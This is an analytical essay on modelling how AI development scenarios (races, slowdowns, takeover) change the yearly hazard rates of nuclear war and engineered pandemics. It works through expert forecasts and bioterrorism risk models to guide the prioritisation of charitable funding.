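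It is hard to tell whether the error overstates or understates the value of resilient foods. If war is more likely in short race scenarios, the covariance term is negative and even a correct average rate would overstate the value. But Denkenberger and colleagues take their rates from decades without an AI race, so their average may be too low, which would understate the value.

They do admit to treating the catastrophes as independent, as if they happened in "two separate universes", although a nuclear war could end the civilisation that would have built AGI. They say the two submodels should depend on each other, but that the interactions are too complex to model rigorously. Adding this link would change what follows a war, but not how likely war is in a race world.

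### Risks that share an AI scenario

A model can also make the assumption without using yearly rates. In Jonas Moss's forum post *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, each existential risk k has a total probability p_k, and a career spent on it would lower that probability by d_k. If the risks are independent, the best career is the one with the highest d_k / (1 − p_k). With a 90% risk from AI and a 10% risk from biology, someone would have to be able to reduce biological risk by nine times as much as AI risk to justify choosing biology.

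Moss then allows the probabilities to be uncertain and shows that the same rule works with their averages, provided that the uncertainties about different causes are independent. A commenter questioned the independence assumption because many uncertainties, such as whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, affect several risks at once. Moss conceded that the assumption might not hold but thought it often would. He wrote that how likely AI is to end the world probably has little to do with how likely a pandemic is to do so.

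That seems right for AI and asteroids but doubtful for AI and engineered pandemics, because the AI scenario can affect both risks. As an invented example, suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 50% AI risk and a 15% biological risk, the other with a 10% AI risk and a 5% biological risk. A career that removes 1% of the biological risk in either world raises the chance of survival by 0.06 percentage points on average. Moss's rule, applied to the average risks of 30% and 10%, gives 0.07. If the two biological risks are swapped, so that the world with the lower AI risk has the higher biological risk, as might happen after a long delay, the correct figure is 0.08.

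The correlation matters because the career removes a fraction of the biological risk, so it does more good where that risk is higher. If the career removed the same number of percentage points in both worlds, and AI and biology were the only risks, using the averages would give the right answer.

### A rate inside the discount rate

The non-AI hazard rate is easy to miss in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The paper uses a constant rate m for extinction from causes other than transformative AI, such as pandemics, nuclear winter and asteroids. Discounting at a rate ρ multiplies the value of a year t years from now by e^(−ρt). Multiplying again by the chance of surviving the other causes until then, e^(−mt), gives e^(−(ρ+m)t). The background risk therefore has the same effect as raising the discount rate by m, so the equations don't need a separate term for m.

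The shortcut works only if m is the same in every scenario being compared. Otherwise, each scenario needs its own discount rate, ρ + m_s. The effect depends on the size of m. With a ρ of 1% a year, raising m from 0.001% to 0.01% lowers the value of a constant future by less than 1%. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.5% lowers it by 27%.

According to the paper, transformative AI might change m, but the direction is unclear. It sets this aside because the risk from misaligned AI seems several orders of magnitude larger than any background risk that AI could remove. That is a reasonable defence in a paper about whether to build transformative AI. But the purpose of funding pandemic prevention is to change m, so the defence would not hold in a model of whether to fund it.

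### A model with scenarios on the AI side

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry to an AI essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates an 11.7% chance of an AGI-related existential catastrophe if AGI is developed by 2070. Scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system account for 5.7 percentage points of this. The other 6.0 come from scenarios in which humans keep control but AI makes another risk worse, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, permanent totalitarianism or a gradual loss of human values.

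The calculation starts with forecasts from users of Metaculus, a forecasting site. They gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if this happened. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. Dividing that by an assumed 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. This division assumes that no AI catastrophe happens before 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070.

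The entry then divides the 26% among 16 scenarios, according to whether competition is intense or mild, AI improves quickly or slowly, one AI system or several dominate, and AI is aligned or misaligned. For each scenario, it estimates what share of the catastrophes involve loss of control and what share are unrecoverable. Loss of control accounts for up to 70% of catastrophes in the most dangerous scenarios, but only 1% if competition is mild, progress is slow and a single aligned system dominates.

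The entry gives intense competition a probability of 60%, assuming that a catastrophe has happened. This is easy to mistake for a scenario-dependent hazard rate, which is the probability of a catastrophe assuming that competition is intense. To convert one into the other, a modeller needs to know how common intense competition is across all futures with AGI. If it occurs in 60% of them, the chance of a catastrophe is 26% whether competition is intense or mild. If it occurs in 40%, the chance is 39% with intense competition and 17% with mild competition.

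The evidence for the 60% figure includes the short gap between leading AI systems, the rise in private investment and American restrictions on chip exports to China. This evidence bears on how common intense competition is in general, but gives no reason to think that such competition is more common in futures that end in catastrophe. If 60% is really the overall probability, the entry assumes that total risk is the same in every scenario and only the type of catastrophe varies. But the entry also says that intense competition and fast progress may well raise the total.

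For nuclear war, the entry cites estimates of a 0.38% yearly chance of an exchange between the United States and Russia and an 11% chance that an exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter, which puts the yearly chance of such a winter at about 0.04%. It says AI would probably raise these numbers considerably, but not by how much. It doesn't divide the 6.0% by cause either, so a modeller can't extract a nuclear or biological rate from it. The entry also uses single numbers instead of ranges, and it warns that including the uncertainty could overturn the conclusion.

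A commenter disputed the biological part. He argued that as long as humans control AI, defence against an AI-designed pathogen would look much the same as defence against any other: early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production. The authors thought that AI could give attackers a large advantage, for instance by helping them release several highly contagious strains at once. They disagreed about how much the biological hazard rate rises in a race world, but neither side gave a number.

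### Whether short timelines undercut other work

The same gap affects a wider debate about how to divide charitable money. In 2025, Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, disputed the claim that the approach of advanced AI makes work in other areas nearly useless, and answered three arguments for it.

One argument against working on problems other than AI is that aligned AI will solve them anyway. The reply is that intelligence alone doesn't remove political, cultural and economic obstacles, that solutions take time to put into practice, and that several years of benefits before AI takes over are still worth having. A second argument is that misaligned AI will destroy everything, including whatever other work has achieved. The reply is that if there is a 90% chance of avoiding this, the other work keeps most of its value.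 A third argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that it is better to wait. The reply is that this also counts against much present work on AI, and that a field which stops working loses its experts.

In an AI-conditioned risk model, the first argument shortens T, the second sets V to zero in takeover worlds, and the third lowers f. All three leave h fixed, so they can only lower the value of work on nuclear or biological risk, and the replies to them can only limit that reduction.

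One commenter doubted that a project which looked good before accounting for AI would often look much better afterwards. Rethink Priorities replied with the example of making it harder to buy ingredients for biological weapons. This may be only a fairly good investment now, because most would-be attackers lack the knowledge to use them. If AI supplied that knowledge, restricting the ingredients would be worth much more, and both h and f would rise in the model.

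Another commenter objected that the essay omitted the possibility that AI could increase nuclear and pandemic risk. This commenter suggested spending less on global poverty, animal welfare and slow climate projects, more on AI, and the same amount on nuclear and pandemic risk. A third proposed a weaker claim, that advanced AI lowers the value of other work by perhaps 50% to 90%. Clatterbuck rejected any such general discount because AI could also make a problem worse or raise the stakes.

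A rough calculation shows how much the hazard rate matters. Suppose a project reduces pandemic risk until the AI transition, and its supporters now expect that transition in 10 years instead of 30. They also now account for a 10% chance of losing the long-run future to misaligned AI. If the hazard rate stays fixed, the project keeps 1/3 × 0.9, or 30%, of its value, well within the commenter's range. If AI doubles the rate, the project keeps 60%. If AI multiplies the rate by more than about 3.3, the project is worth more than before.

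The calculation assumes that the project starts working at once. A project that needs five years to take effect would lose half of the ten-year period but only a sixth of the thirty-year one. A commenter in a separate forum discussion also distinguished between fast and slow projects, arguing that nuclear and pandemic work might stay about as important as before, because AI probably makes both catastrophes more likely, but that funders should move away from slow projects such as large cuts in nuclear arsenals. The commenter added that adapting to extreme weather in the next two decades would become more important relative to cutting emissions.

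A higher hazard rate does not settle the whole dispute, because the first commenter mainly argued that AI matters so much that working on it is nearly always better, even if other work keeps its full value. To answer that, a funder has to compare the pandemic project with an actual AI project, including what each costs and how much risk it removes.

### Why modellers keep one rate

The most common reason for using the same rate in every scenario is a lack of data. Sandberg bases his nuclear rate on 77 years without a nuclear war, but he can't infer from those years how likely one would be during a race to build AGI. Any separate rate for a race world would be mostly judgement, but a modeller who uses the historical rate there is also judging that the race has no effect. McAleese has the better defence that he needs only the right order of magnitude. That works for his one-year delay, where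 the two sides of the comparison differ by a factor of 300, but not for the 100 millionth dollar in Sandberg's version, where they differ by a factor of 3 or 4.

A single rate is also easier to inspect. Denkenberger and colleagues put their model online and invited readers to change any input they disagree with. A reader can replace one war rate in seconds, whereas a different rate for each scenario would require a new model structure and several more guesses. Changing inputs helps less with this problem, however, because a new war rate applies to every AI scenario at once.

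*The Economics of p(doom)* mentions that AI's effect on the background risk could go in either direction. This is a stronger reason for using a single rate than it may seem. If AI is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, by similar amounts and in scenarios with similar stakes, the errors cancel and the single rate gives the right average. The argument fails once the modeller has some reason to expect higher rates in particular scenarios.

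Some models leave the matter out because they address a narrower question. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines when superintelligence should arrive from the point of view of people who already exist. Its models include progress in AI safety, differences in quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits, and for many settings they favour moving quickly even at a high risk of catastrophe. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already long. The conditional values in these models are those of people alive today, so a funder concerned with the long-run future would have to replace them before using the results.

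## Defining the scenarios and assigning each catastrophe to one cause

Separate hazard rates only help if the scenarios separate dangerous futures from safer ones. A modeller who divided the future by which company first builds AGI would probably arrive at almost the same rate of nuclear war in each scenario. The opposite mistake is a scenario so broad that it contains both very safe and very dangerous futures. The covariance term then reappears inside it:

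E[hTV] = Σ p_s × E[h|s] × E[TV|s] + Σ p_s × Cov(h, TV|s),

where E[h|s] is the average rate within scenario s. A modeller who uses one average rate per scenario captures the first sum and loses the second. The boundaries should therefore fall where the rate changes, so that it varies little within each scenario or at least doesn't rise and fall with TV.

Existing scenario sets often use variables chosen for other purposes. The Centre for Future Generations builds its five scenarios from two variables. One of them, whether automated AI research leads to rapid growth in capabilities, mainly determines the exposure time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power* reports a survey in which more than 350 experts predicted how concentrated AI capabilities and how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. Coherent governance probably has more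 to do with the hazard rate, because governments that can agree on rules for AI are more likely to manage a crisis. A model of nuclear or biological risk needs at least one variable that affects the hazard rate.

### Paths and outcomes

A race describes how a future unfolds and a takeover describes how it ends, so the same future can include both. The definition of a race world excludes takeovers by requiring that humans keep control. But a delay can also end in a takeover, and that future would count as both a delay world and a takeover world. The takeover category also groups futures with short races together with futures with long delays, although these have different exposure times and probably different hazard rates.

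A two-way table solves both problems. The probabilities are invented, but their totals match the 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of the earlier example.

| Path before the AI transition | Humans keep control | Misaligned AI takes control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Agreed slowdown | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Technical plateau | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Delay forced by war | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
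| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The race world is the top left cell, the delay world is the three cells below it, and the takeover world is the right-hand column. The hazard rate and the exposure time depend on the row, because they apply before the transition, when nobody knows who will end up in control. The conditional value depends mostly on the column. If this value is 1 where humans keep control and 0 where they don't, its average in each row is the chance that humans keep control: 73% after a race, 94% after an agreed slowdown, 87% after a plateau and 83% after a delay forced by war. The modeller can then run four paths, one for each row, instead of eight cells.

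This shortcut fails if the non-AI hazard rate is related to the outcome within a row. For example, a government that can't supervise AI companies may also be bad at supervising laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Biological risk would then be higher in the futures that end in takeover, where the least is at stake, so the row averages would overstate the expected loss. Splitting the row into one for strong governments and one for weak governments would fix this.

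The rows also have to cover every possible path. The example has no row for a future in which one country is so far ahead that nobody races it, and a real model might need one.

A path should be the course AI would take if no other catastrophe interrupted it. If a modeller instead defines a race as any future in which AGI arrives by 2032, a future in which nuclear war stops AI development in 2030 counts as a delay. The race then looks safer than it is, because wars that interrupt it are counted under delay. Medical researchers call a similar error immortal time bias. When patients who die before receiving a treatment are counted as untreated, the treatment looks more protective than it is.

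### Why the cause of a delay matters

An agreed slowdown requires governments that can negotiate, inspect each other's data centres and enforce rules at home, so it suggests lower tension and higher state capacity than a race. It may also be unlikely. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, more than 80% of the experts scored the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 out of 100, and the median score was 29. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but governments would have to act on that view together.

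A technical plateau requires no cooperation. The Centre for Future Generations lists five inputs that could run into limits: computing power, data, algorithms, capital and system design. The effect on other risks could depend on which input is limited. A shortage of capital might come with a recession that weakens governments, while a lack of new algorithms might leave politics much as it is. In either case, existing AI systems would keep spreading, and so would any help they give to people who want to make pathogens or defend against them.

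A delay forced by war is the hardest to model because the war may itself be one of the catastrophes being modeled. If a nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity and stops AI development, it belongs in the hazard rate of the path on which it began. The forced-delay row should contain only wars below the model's threshold for a catastrophe, such as a conventional war that destroys chip factories. Otherwise the same war would be counted twice, as a scenario and as a hazard.

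The rate in this row will also change over time. Suppose the yearly rate of nuclear war is 0.8% during three years of racing, 5% during two years of conventional war and 0.5% during the 15 years that follow. The risk over 20 years is 18%, about the same as with a constant rate of 1%, but half of the accumulated hazard comes from the two years of conventional war. Using the constant rate would therefore badly mislead someone deciding when a project has to be ready.

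Merging the three kinds of delay may have little effect on the overall estimate. If the yearly hazard rate is 0.2% for the agreed slowdown, 0.5% for the plateau and 1% for the forced delay, and each lasts 20 years, the average risk is 8.5%, weighted by the table's probabilities for futures in which humans keep control. A single merged rate of 0.45% gives 8.6%. However, the merged rate would more than double the estimated risk for an agreed slowdown, from 3.9% to 8.6%.

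### How the value at stake changes with the date

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia and Will compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming no AI takeover, they estimate the chance of a near-best future in each case by multiplying the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining between value systems.

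| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future, Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future, Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Chance of avoiding other catastrophes, Mia | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Chance of avoiding other catastrophes, Will | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |

Both researchers give the highest value to the 2035 timeline. An early date makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. By these estimates, preventing an extinction-level pandemic would preserve a future worth 29% to 54% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, before accounting for any difference in hazard rates.

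Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says that estimates made on another day could easily have put the short timeline first. Mia's published inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given, although 2035 still comes out highest.

To use these values as V_s, a modeller has to make two corrections. The values assume no takeover, so the modeller should multiply each by the chance of avoiding one on that timeline. They also include the chance of avoiding other catastrophes, which the modeller should divide out because the hazard rate h_s already covers it. The second correction changes the values by at most about 5%, but the first could change them much more.

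The last two rows of the table also imply a rough hazard rate. Between the 2027 and 2045 timelines, the chance of another catastrophe within about a century rises by 2 percentage points in Mia's estimates and 3 in Will's, or 0.11 and 0.17 points per extra year of waiting. Forethought suggests that the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because early AI could make engineered pandemics more likely and great powers may fight. A later date also changes how well prepared the world is when the transition comes, so these figures don't isolate the risk added by each year of waiting.

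AI research could become fully automated in 2045 after a treaty, a plateau or a war, so a modeller who adopts Forethought's dates still needs the rows of the two-way table to distinguish these paths.

### How risky a race is and how much risk it adds

The risk a race adds is the hazard rate during the race minus the rate the same world would have without it. This difference can be much smaller than the difference in hazard rate between worlds with a race and worlds without one, because hostility between great powers can cause both a race and a war.

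Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how fear of a rival's rise can strengthen the sense of an AI arms race, and how an arms race can in turn discourage cooperation and raise the chance of armed conflict. Hostility can also lead to war more directly. In a UN survey of 1,300 people described in allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, the link between geopolitical tension and war was the strongest of 705 connections between risks. The survey records perceptions, and neither source measures how much of the danger comes from the race itself.

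In an invented example that illustrates the difference, high and low hostility are equally likely. A race occurs in 80% of high-hostility worlds and 30% of low-hostility worlds, or 55% overall. A race raises the yearly rate of nuclear war by 0.2 percentage points at either level of hostility.

| | Rate with a race | Rate without a race |
|---|---|---|
| High hostility | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Low hostility | 0.3% | 0.1% |
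| Average over the worlds where this happens | 0.81% | 0.26% |

The average rate is 0.55 points higher in worlds with a race than in worlds without one. This difference is nearly three times what the race itself adds, because 73% of the worlds with a race are also hostile, compared with 22% of those without one.

A funder choosing between pathogen surveillance and arms control usually can't affect whether a race happens, so they need the 0.81%, whatever its causes. A policymaker considering an agreement to end the race needs the 0.2 points, as does a funder who wants to pay for a campaign for one.

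Confusing an end to the race with a reduction in hostility could make a slowdown look much safer than it is. Suppose an agreement ends a five-year race and brings a twenty-year delay. The risk of nuclear war during the race would have been 4.0%. If the agreement left hostility unchanged, the annual rate would fall only to 0.61%, and the risk over the delay would be 11.5%. If it also reduced hostility and the rate fell to 0.26%, the risk over the delay would be 5.0%. The benefit for AI safety might justify even the higher risk, but a modeller has to specify what the agreement changes.

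The bias can also go the other way. If close trade between rich countries encourages a commercial race and discourages war, the gap in average rates will understate the risk that a race adds, because race worlds will also tend to have closer trade.

A modeller can deal with this by estimating the rates separately for high and low hostility. The average rate for the race world weights these estimates by how common each level of hostility is when a race occurs. To find how much risk a race adds, the modeller compares the rates with and without a race at each level of hostility, then averages the differences over the worlds the policy would affect.

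### Where to count a pandemic made with AI

If terrorists use an AI model to design a pathogen, a modeller could count the resulting pandemic as biological risk, as AI risk or as both. Published estimates follow different conventions. Forethought includes AI-designed pandemics and great-power wars over AI among its "other" catastrophes, separate from AI takeover. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat AI as a risk factor that makes existing dangers such as nuclear war more likely, so the catastrophe keeps its original label. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* counts a superweapon that terrorists develop with AI as a misuse risk and a takeover by misaligned AI as an accident risk.

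A *Lancet* commission classifies AI-made biological weapons as "malicious use of AI". Its list of 17 threats, reproduced in Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning*, also includes natural pandemics, but not pandemics engineered without AI. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the commission expects malicious AI to cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, roughly as many as natural pandemics. Using the figure for natural pandemics as the total biological risk would leave out all deliberate attacks.

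The opposite danger is double counting. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* describes a study in which 272 experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm through 2030 from each of 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 21.5% to dangerous AI capabilities (which include help with weapons), 21% to AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% to competition between AI developers. If competition led a company to release an untested model and terrorists used it to build a weapon, the attack could belong in all three categories. The chance of at least one of the three is therefore between 21.5%, if they overlap completely, and 59.1%, if they never overlap. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the study counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so these percentages would be far too high as hazard rates for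 the death of a tenth of humanity.

A workable rule is to classify each catastrophe by who causes it. If people cause it, it counts as nuclear or biological, depending on the means they use, and is labelled AI-enabled where that applies. If a misaligned AI releases a pathogen to take control, the event counts as a takeover. A pandemic that a misaligned AI causes without gaining control fits neither case, so the modeller has to choose a category and state the choice. The biological hazard rate therefore covers every pandemic that people cause, with or without AI. Biodefence funders need this rate because a vaccine works equally well whether a person or an AI designed the virus.

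Each event should count once in the total risk, but more than one kind of work can prevent it. Biodefence, for example, could also help against a takeover that uses a pathogen. Suppose the risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe is 2%, the risk of a takeover is 10%, and a fifth of takeovers would depend on a pathogen. If biodefence prevents 10% of the human-caused catastrophes and 5% of the takeovers that depend on a pathogen, it lowers total risk by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 percentage points. Counting only the human-caused catastrophes would miss a third of that reduction.

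Comparing a biological risk that excludes AI takeovers with an AI risk that includes them therefore favours AI work somewhat. The bias is probably not huge, because an AI that could not use a pathogen might take over another way.

### The expert panel's forecasts

Labels also affect the best available evidence on how catastrophic risk varies with AI progress, which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. The ninth wave of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the institute summarised the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

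The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying within that period. It asked about catastrophes from any cause and about AI-related ones, and described two courses of AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts, including those without a scenario, which come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

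| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-related, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Any cause, no scenario given | | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any cause, rapid progress | | | 15% |

Under rapid progress, the AI-related risk is five times as high over the longer periods and more than twelve times as high up to 2030. The forecasters gave a causal explanation, writing that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But forecasters asked about a world with rapid progress may also consider what else would be true of that world. The institute claims only to "partially identify" the additional risk.

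Superforecasters were less worried than the experts. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives their median probability of an AI catastrophe, not conditional on any scenario, as 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. The 2100 figure is about half the experts' figure.

The institute's summary doesn't give the median risk of a catastrophe from any cause under slow progress, but one rough way to estimate it is from AI's share of the total risk. The institute calculated that share for each respondent, and the median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Dividing the 2% risk from AI under slow progress by 0.30 gives a total of 6.7%.

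The other way uses the scenarios' probabilities. In *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the overall risk is 10% and the risk under rapid progress is 15%, the average risk over the other two scenarios is 8.5%. If slow progress is no more dangerous than moderate progress, its risk should be at most 8.5%. However, this calculation treats medians as averages and relies on scenario probabilities from an earlier survey. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also criticises the question behind those probabilities, which made respondents choose between three fixed scenarios. A respondent who expected something else may have picked the nearest one.

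### Does the rest of the risk stay the same?

Subtracting the AI-related risk from the total leaves 5 percentage points by 2100 under rapid progress and 4.7 points under slow progress, using the reconstructed 6.7% for the slow scenario. The forecasts made without a scenario also leave 5 points. These similar remainders look like good evidence for the independence assumption.

But a difference between medians need not be the median difference, because different people can be in the middle on each question. An invented panel of three forecasters produces every median used in the subtraction:

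| Risk by 2100 | Slow: AI | Slow: other | Slow: AI share | Rapid: AI | Rapid: other | Rapid: AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2% | 2% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| Forecaster B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 30% | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Forecaster C | 3% | 9% | 25% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 67% |

All three forecasters expect more non-AI risk under rapid progress, and A and B expect more than twice as much. Yet dividing the median AI risk by the median AI share again gives a total of 6.7% for slow progress, which leaves the same 4.7 points for non-AI risk, when the true median is 2%. One could just as easily invent a panel with the same published medians in which everyone expects less non-AI risk under rapid progress.

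Even if the subtraction were reliable, the result would still depend on how forecasters label catastrophes. According to Insider.gr, those who described how AI could kill so many people mentioned engineered pathogens and AI-triggered nuclear escalation. Suppose pandemics made without AI contribute 2 percentage points of risk in both scenarios, while those made with AI contribute 0.5 points under slow progress and 4 points under rapid progress. Total pandemic risk then rises from 2.5 to 6 points, but the part labelled non-AI stays at 2.

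If attackers used AI for nearly everything under rapid progress, pandemics that would have happened anyway would also count as AI catastrophes. The non-AI remainder should then shrink, and if it stayed at five points, that would suggest some other danger had grown. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey seem to disagree about what counts as an AI catastrophe, which may explain some of the variation in AI's share. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own. The institute also has separate forecasts made by AI models, which count only catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause". That could exclude an attack that people planned with AI help. These forecasts put the AI risk by 2100 at 12.3% and the total at 19%, which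 leaves 6.7 points for other causes.

The forecasts also give cumulative risk, while the independence assumption is about the yearly rate. A 5% risk spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100 is about 0.07% a year. If rapid progress brought the AI transition within ten years and ended today's risks, the same 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% a year until then. Two scenarios with equal remainders could therefore have hazard rates that differ by a factor of seven.

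The Forecasting Research Institute could correct the subtraction by using the answers it already has to calculate the non-AI remainder for each respondent, then comparing the remainders between the two scenarios. To get a rate that a modeller could use, it would have to ask a different question. Respondents would estimate, under each AI scenario, the probability of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity in each year before the AI transition, whether or not AI was used to make it.

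## Estimating biological risk in each scenario

Forecasters don't seem to have given a yearly pandemic rate for each AI scenario, so a modeller has to build one from parts. A deliberate epidemic requires someone who attempts an attack, has the ability to make a pathogen, gets past the safeguards and releases something that spreads. The yearly rate is then roughly

h = N × a × s × g,

where N is the number of people who attempt an attack in a year, a is the share of them who are able to make a pathogen, s is the chance that safeguards fail to stop an able attacker, and g is the chance that the outbreak grows into an epidemic. (Strictly, the product is the expected number of epidemics per year, but this is nearly the same as the probability when both are small.) Laboratory accidents need a separate term, with the number of risky experiments in place of N.

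AI can change all four parts. It could raise a by teaching laboratory skills and raise N by making an attack look feasible. It could move s and g in either direction, because attackers and defenders can both use it.

### From test results to a yearly rate

Righetti (2025) estimates such a product in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. The model covers only lone attackers, meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Because the model leaves out states and larger groups, Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

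The model compares a baseline with a future in which AI has passed two thresholds. The first is met when a controlled trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is met when a panel of judges rates attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. The table shows Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where passing the thresholds changes them.

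| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Chance of getting past safeguards | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

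The first two rows give N. Before the thresholds are reached, two or three people a year attempt an attack worldwide, and about three quarters of them have no science degree and almost no chance of success. Someone with a biology PhD attempts one only about once every 22 years. This fits the historical record. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

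Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives 0.17% a year. Righetti's published figure is 0.15%, from a simulation that draws each input from a range. PhDs account for about 70% of the total, although they rarely try. After the thresholds are crossed, the same calculation gives 1.4%, compared with a published 1.0%. Graduates then account for 63% of the total.

Greater ability alone would multiply the risk by 4.7. The doubled attempt rate among people without a PhD contributes another factor of 1.7. The chance of getting past safeguards doesn't change, which is odd given that the second threshold is about planning an attack. (The summary table in Righetti's report labels this row as the share who would be caught. The published totals fit better if it is the share who get through, which is also how the model defines the parameter.)

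The groups have to stay separate for the same reason the AI scenarios do. PhDs are both the most able and the most likely to try, so attempts and ability are correlated. Averaging each row over the whole population before multiplying would give a baseline of only 0.03% a year.

AI's effect on biological risk also depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti assumes that about half of them give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, roughly a third would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. An AI system that helps only the most determined novices therefore adds little to the total risk.

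The level of risk is far less certain than the increase. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% after the thresholds. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% after the thresholds, a sixfold increase compared with Righetti's increase of about sevenfold. But the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers, which may have drawn their estimates closer to those numbers.

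Expected deaths from lone attackers rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year in the model. If AI also helped to identify more dangerous viruses, the figure would be about 50,000. The multiplier for severe pandemics could therefore be much higher than the multiplier for epidemics in general.

### What experts expected

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to directly estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had gained particular capabilities by early 2026. About three fifths of the experts worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

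| Assumption | Median expert's risk per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The generalists gave similar answers. In the last row, AI companies stop users from getting around their models' restrictions, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The AI safeguards also require the most capable models to be proprietary, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Together, these measures remove nearly nine tenths of the added risk.

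The second and third rows seem to be in the wrong order. A world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza should be more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a written test. Perhaps the forecasters took a high test score as a sign of much broader ability. The study supports a multiplier of about four or five, but not a ranking of the capabilities. The 0.3% already includes some chance that AI would gain these capabilities by 2028, so the increase over a world without them is slightly larger.

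The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the institute tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 therefore rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. But respondents who expected no AI to pass the test until the 2030s probably imagined that the one that passed would be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 was. If so, they misjudged both the date and what passing would mean, and 1.5% is too high.

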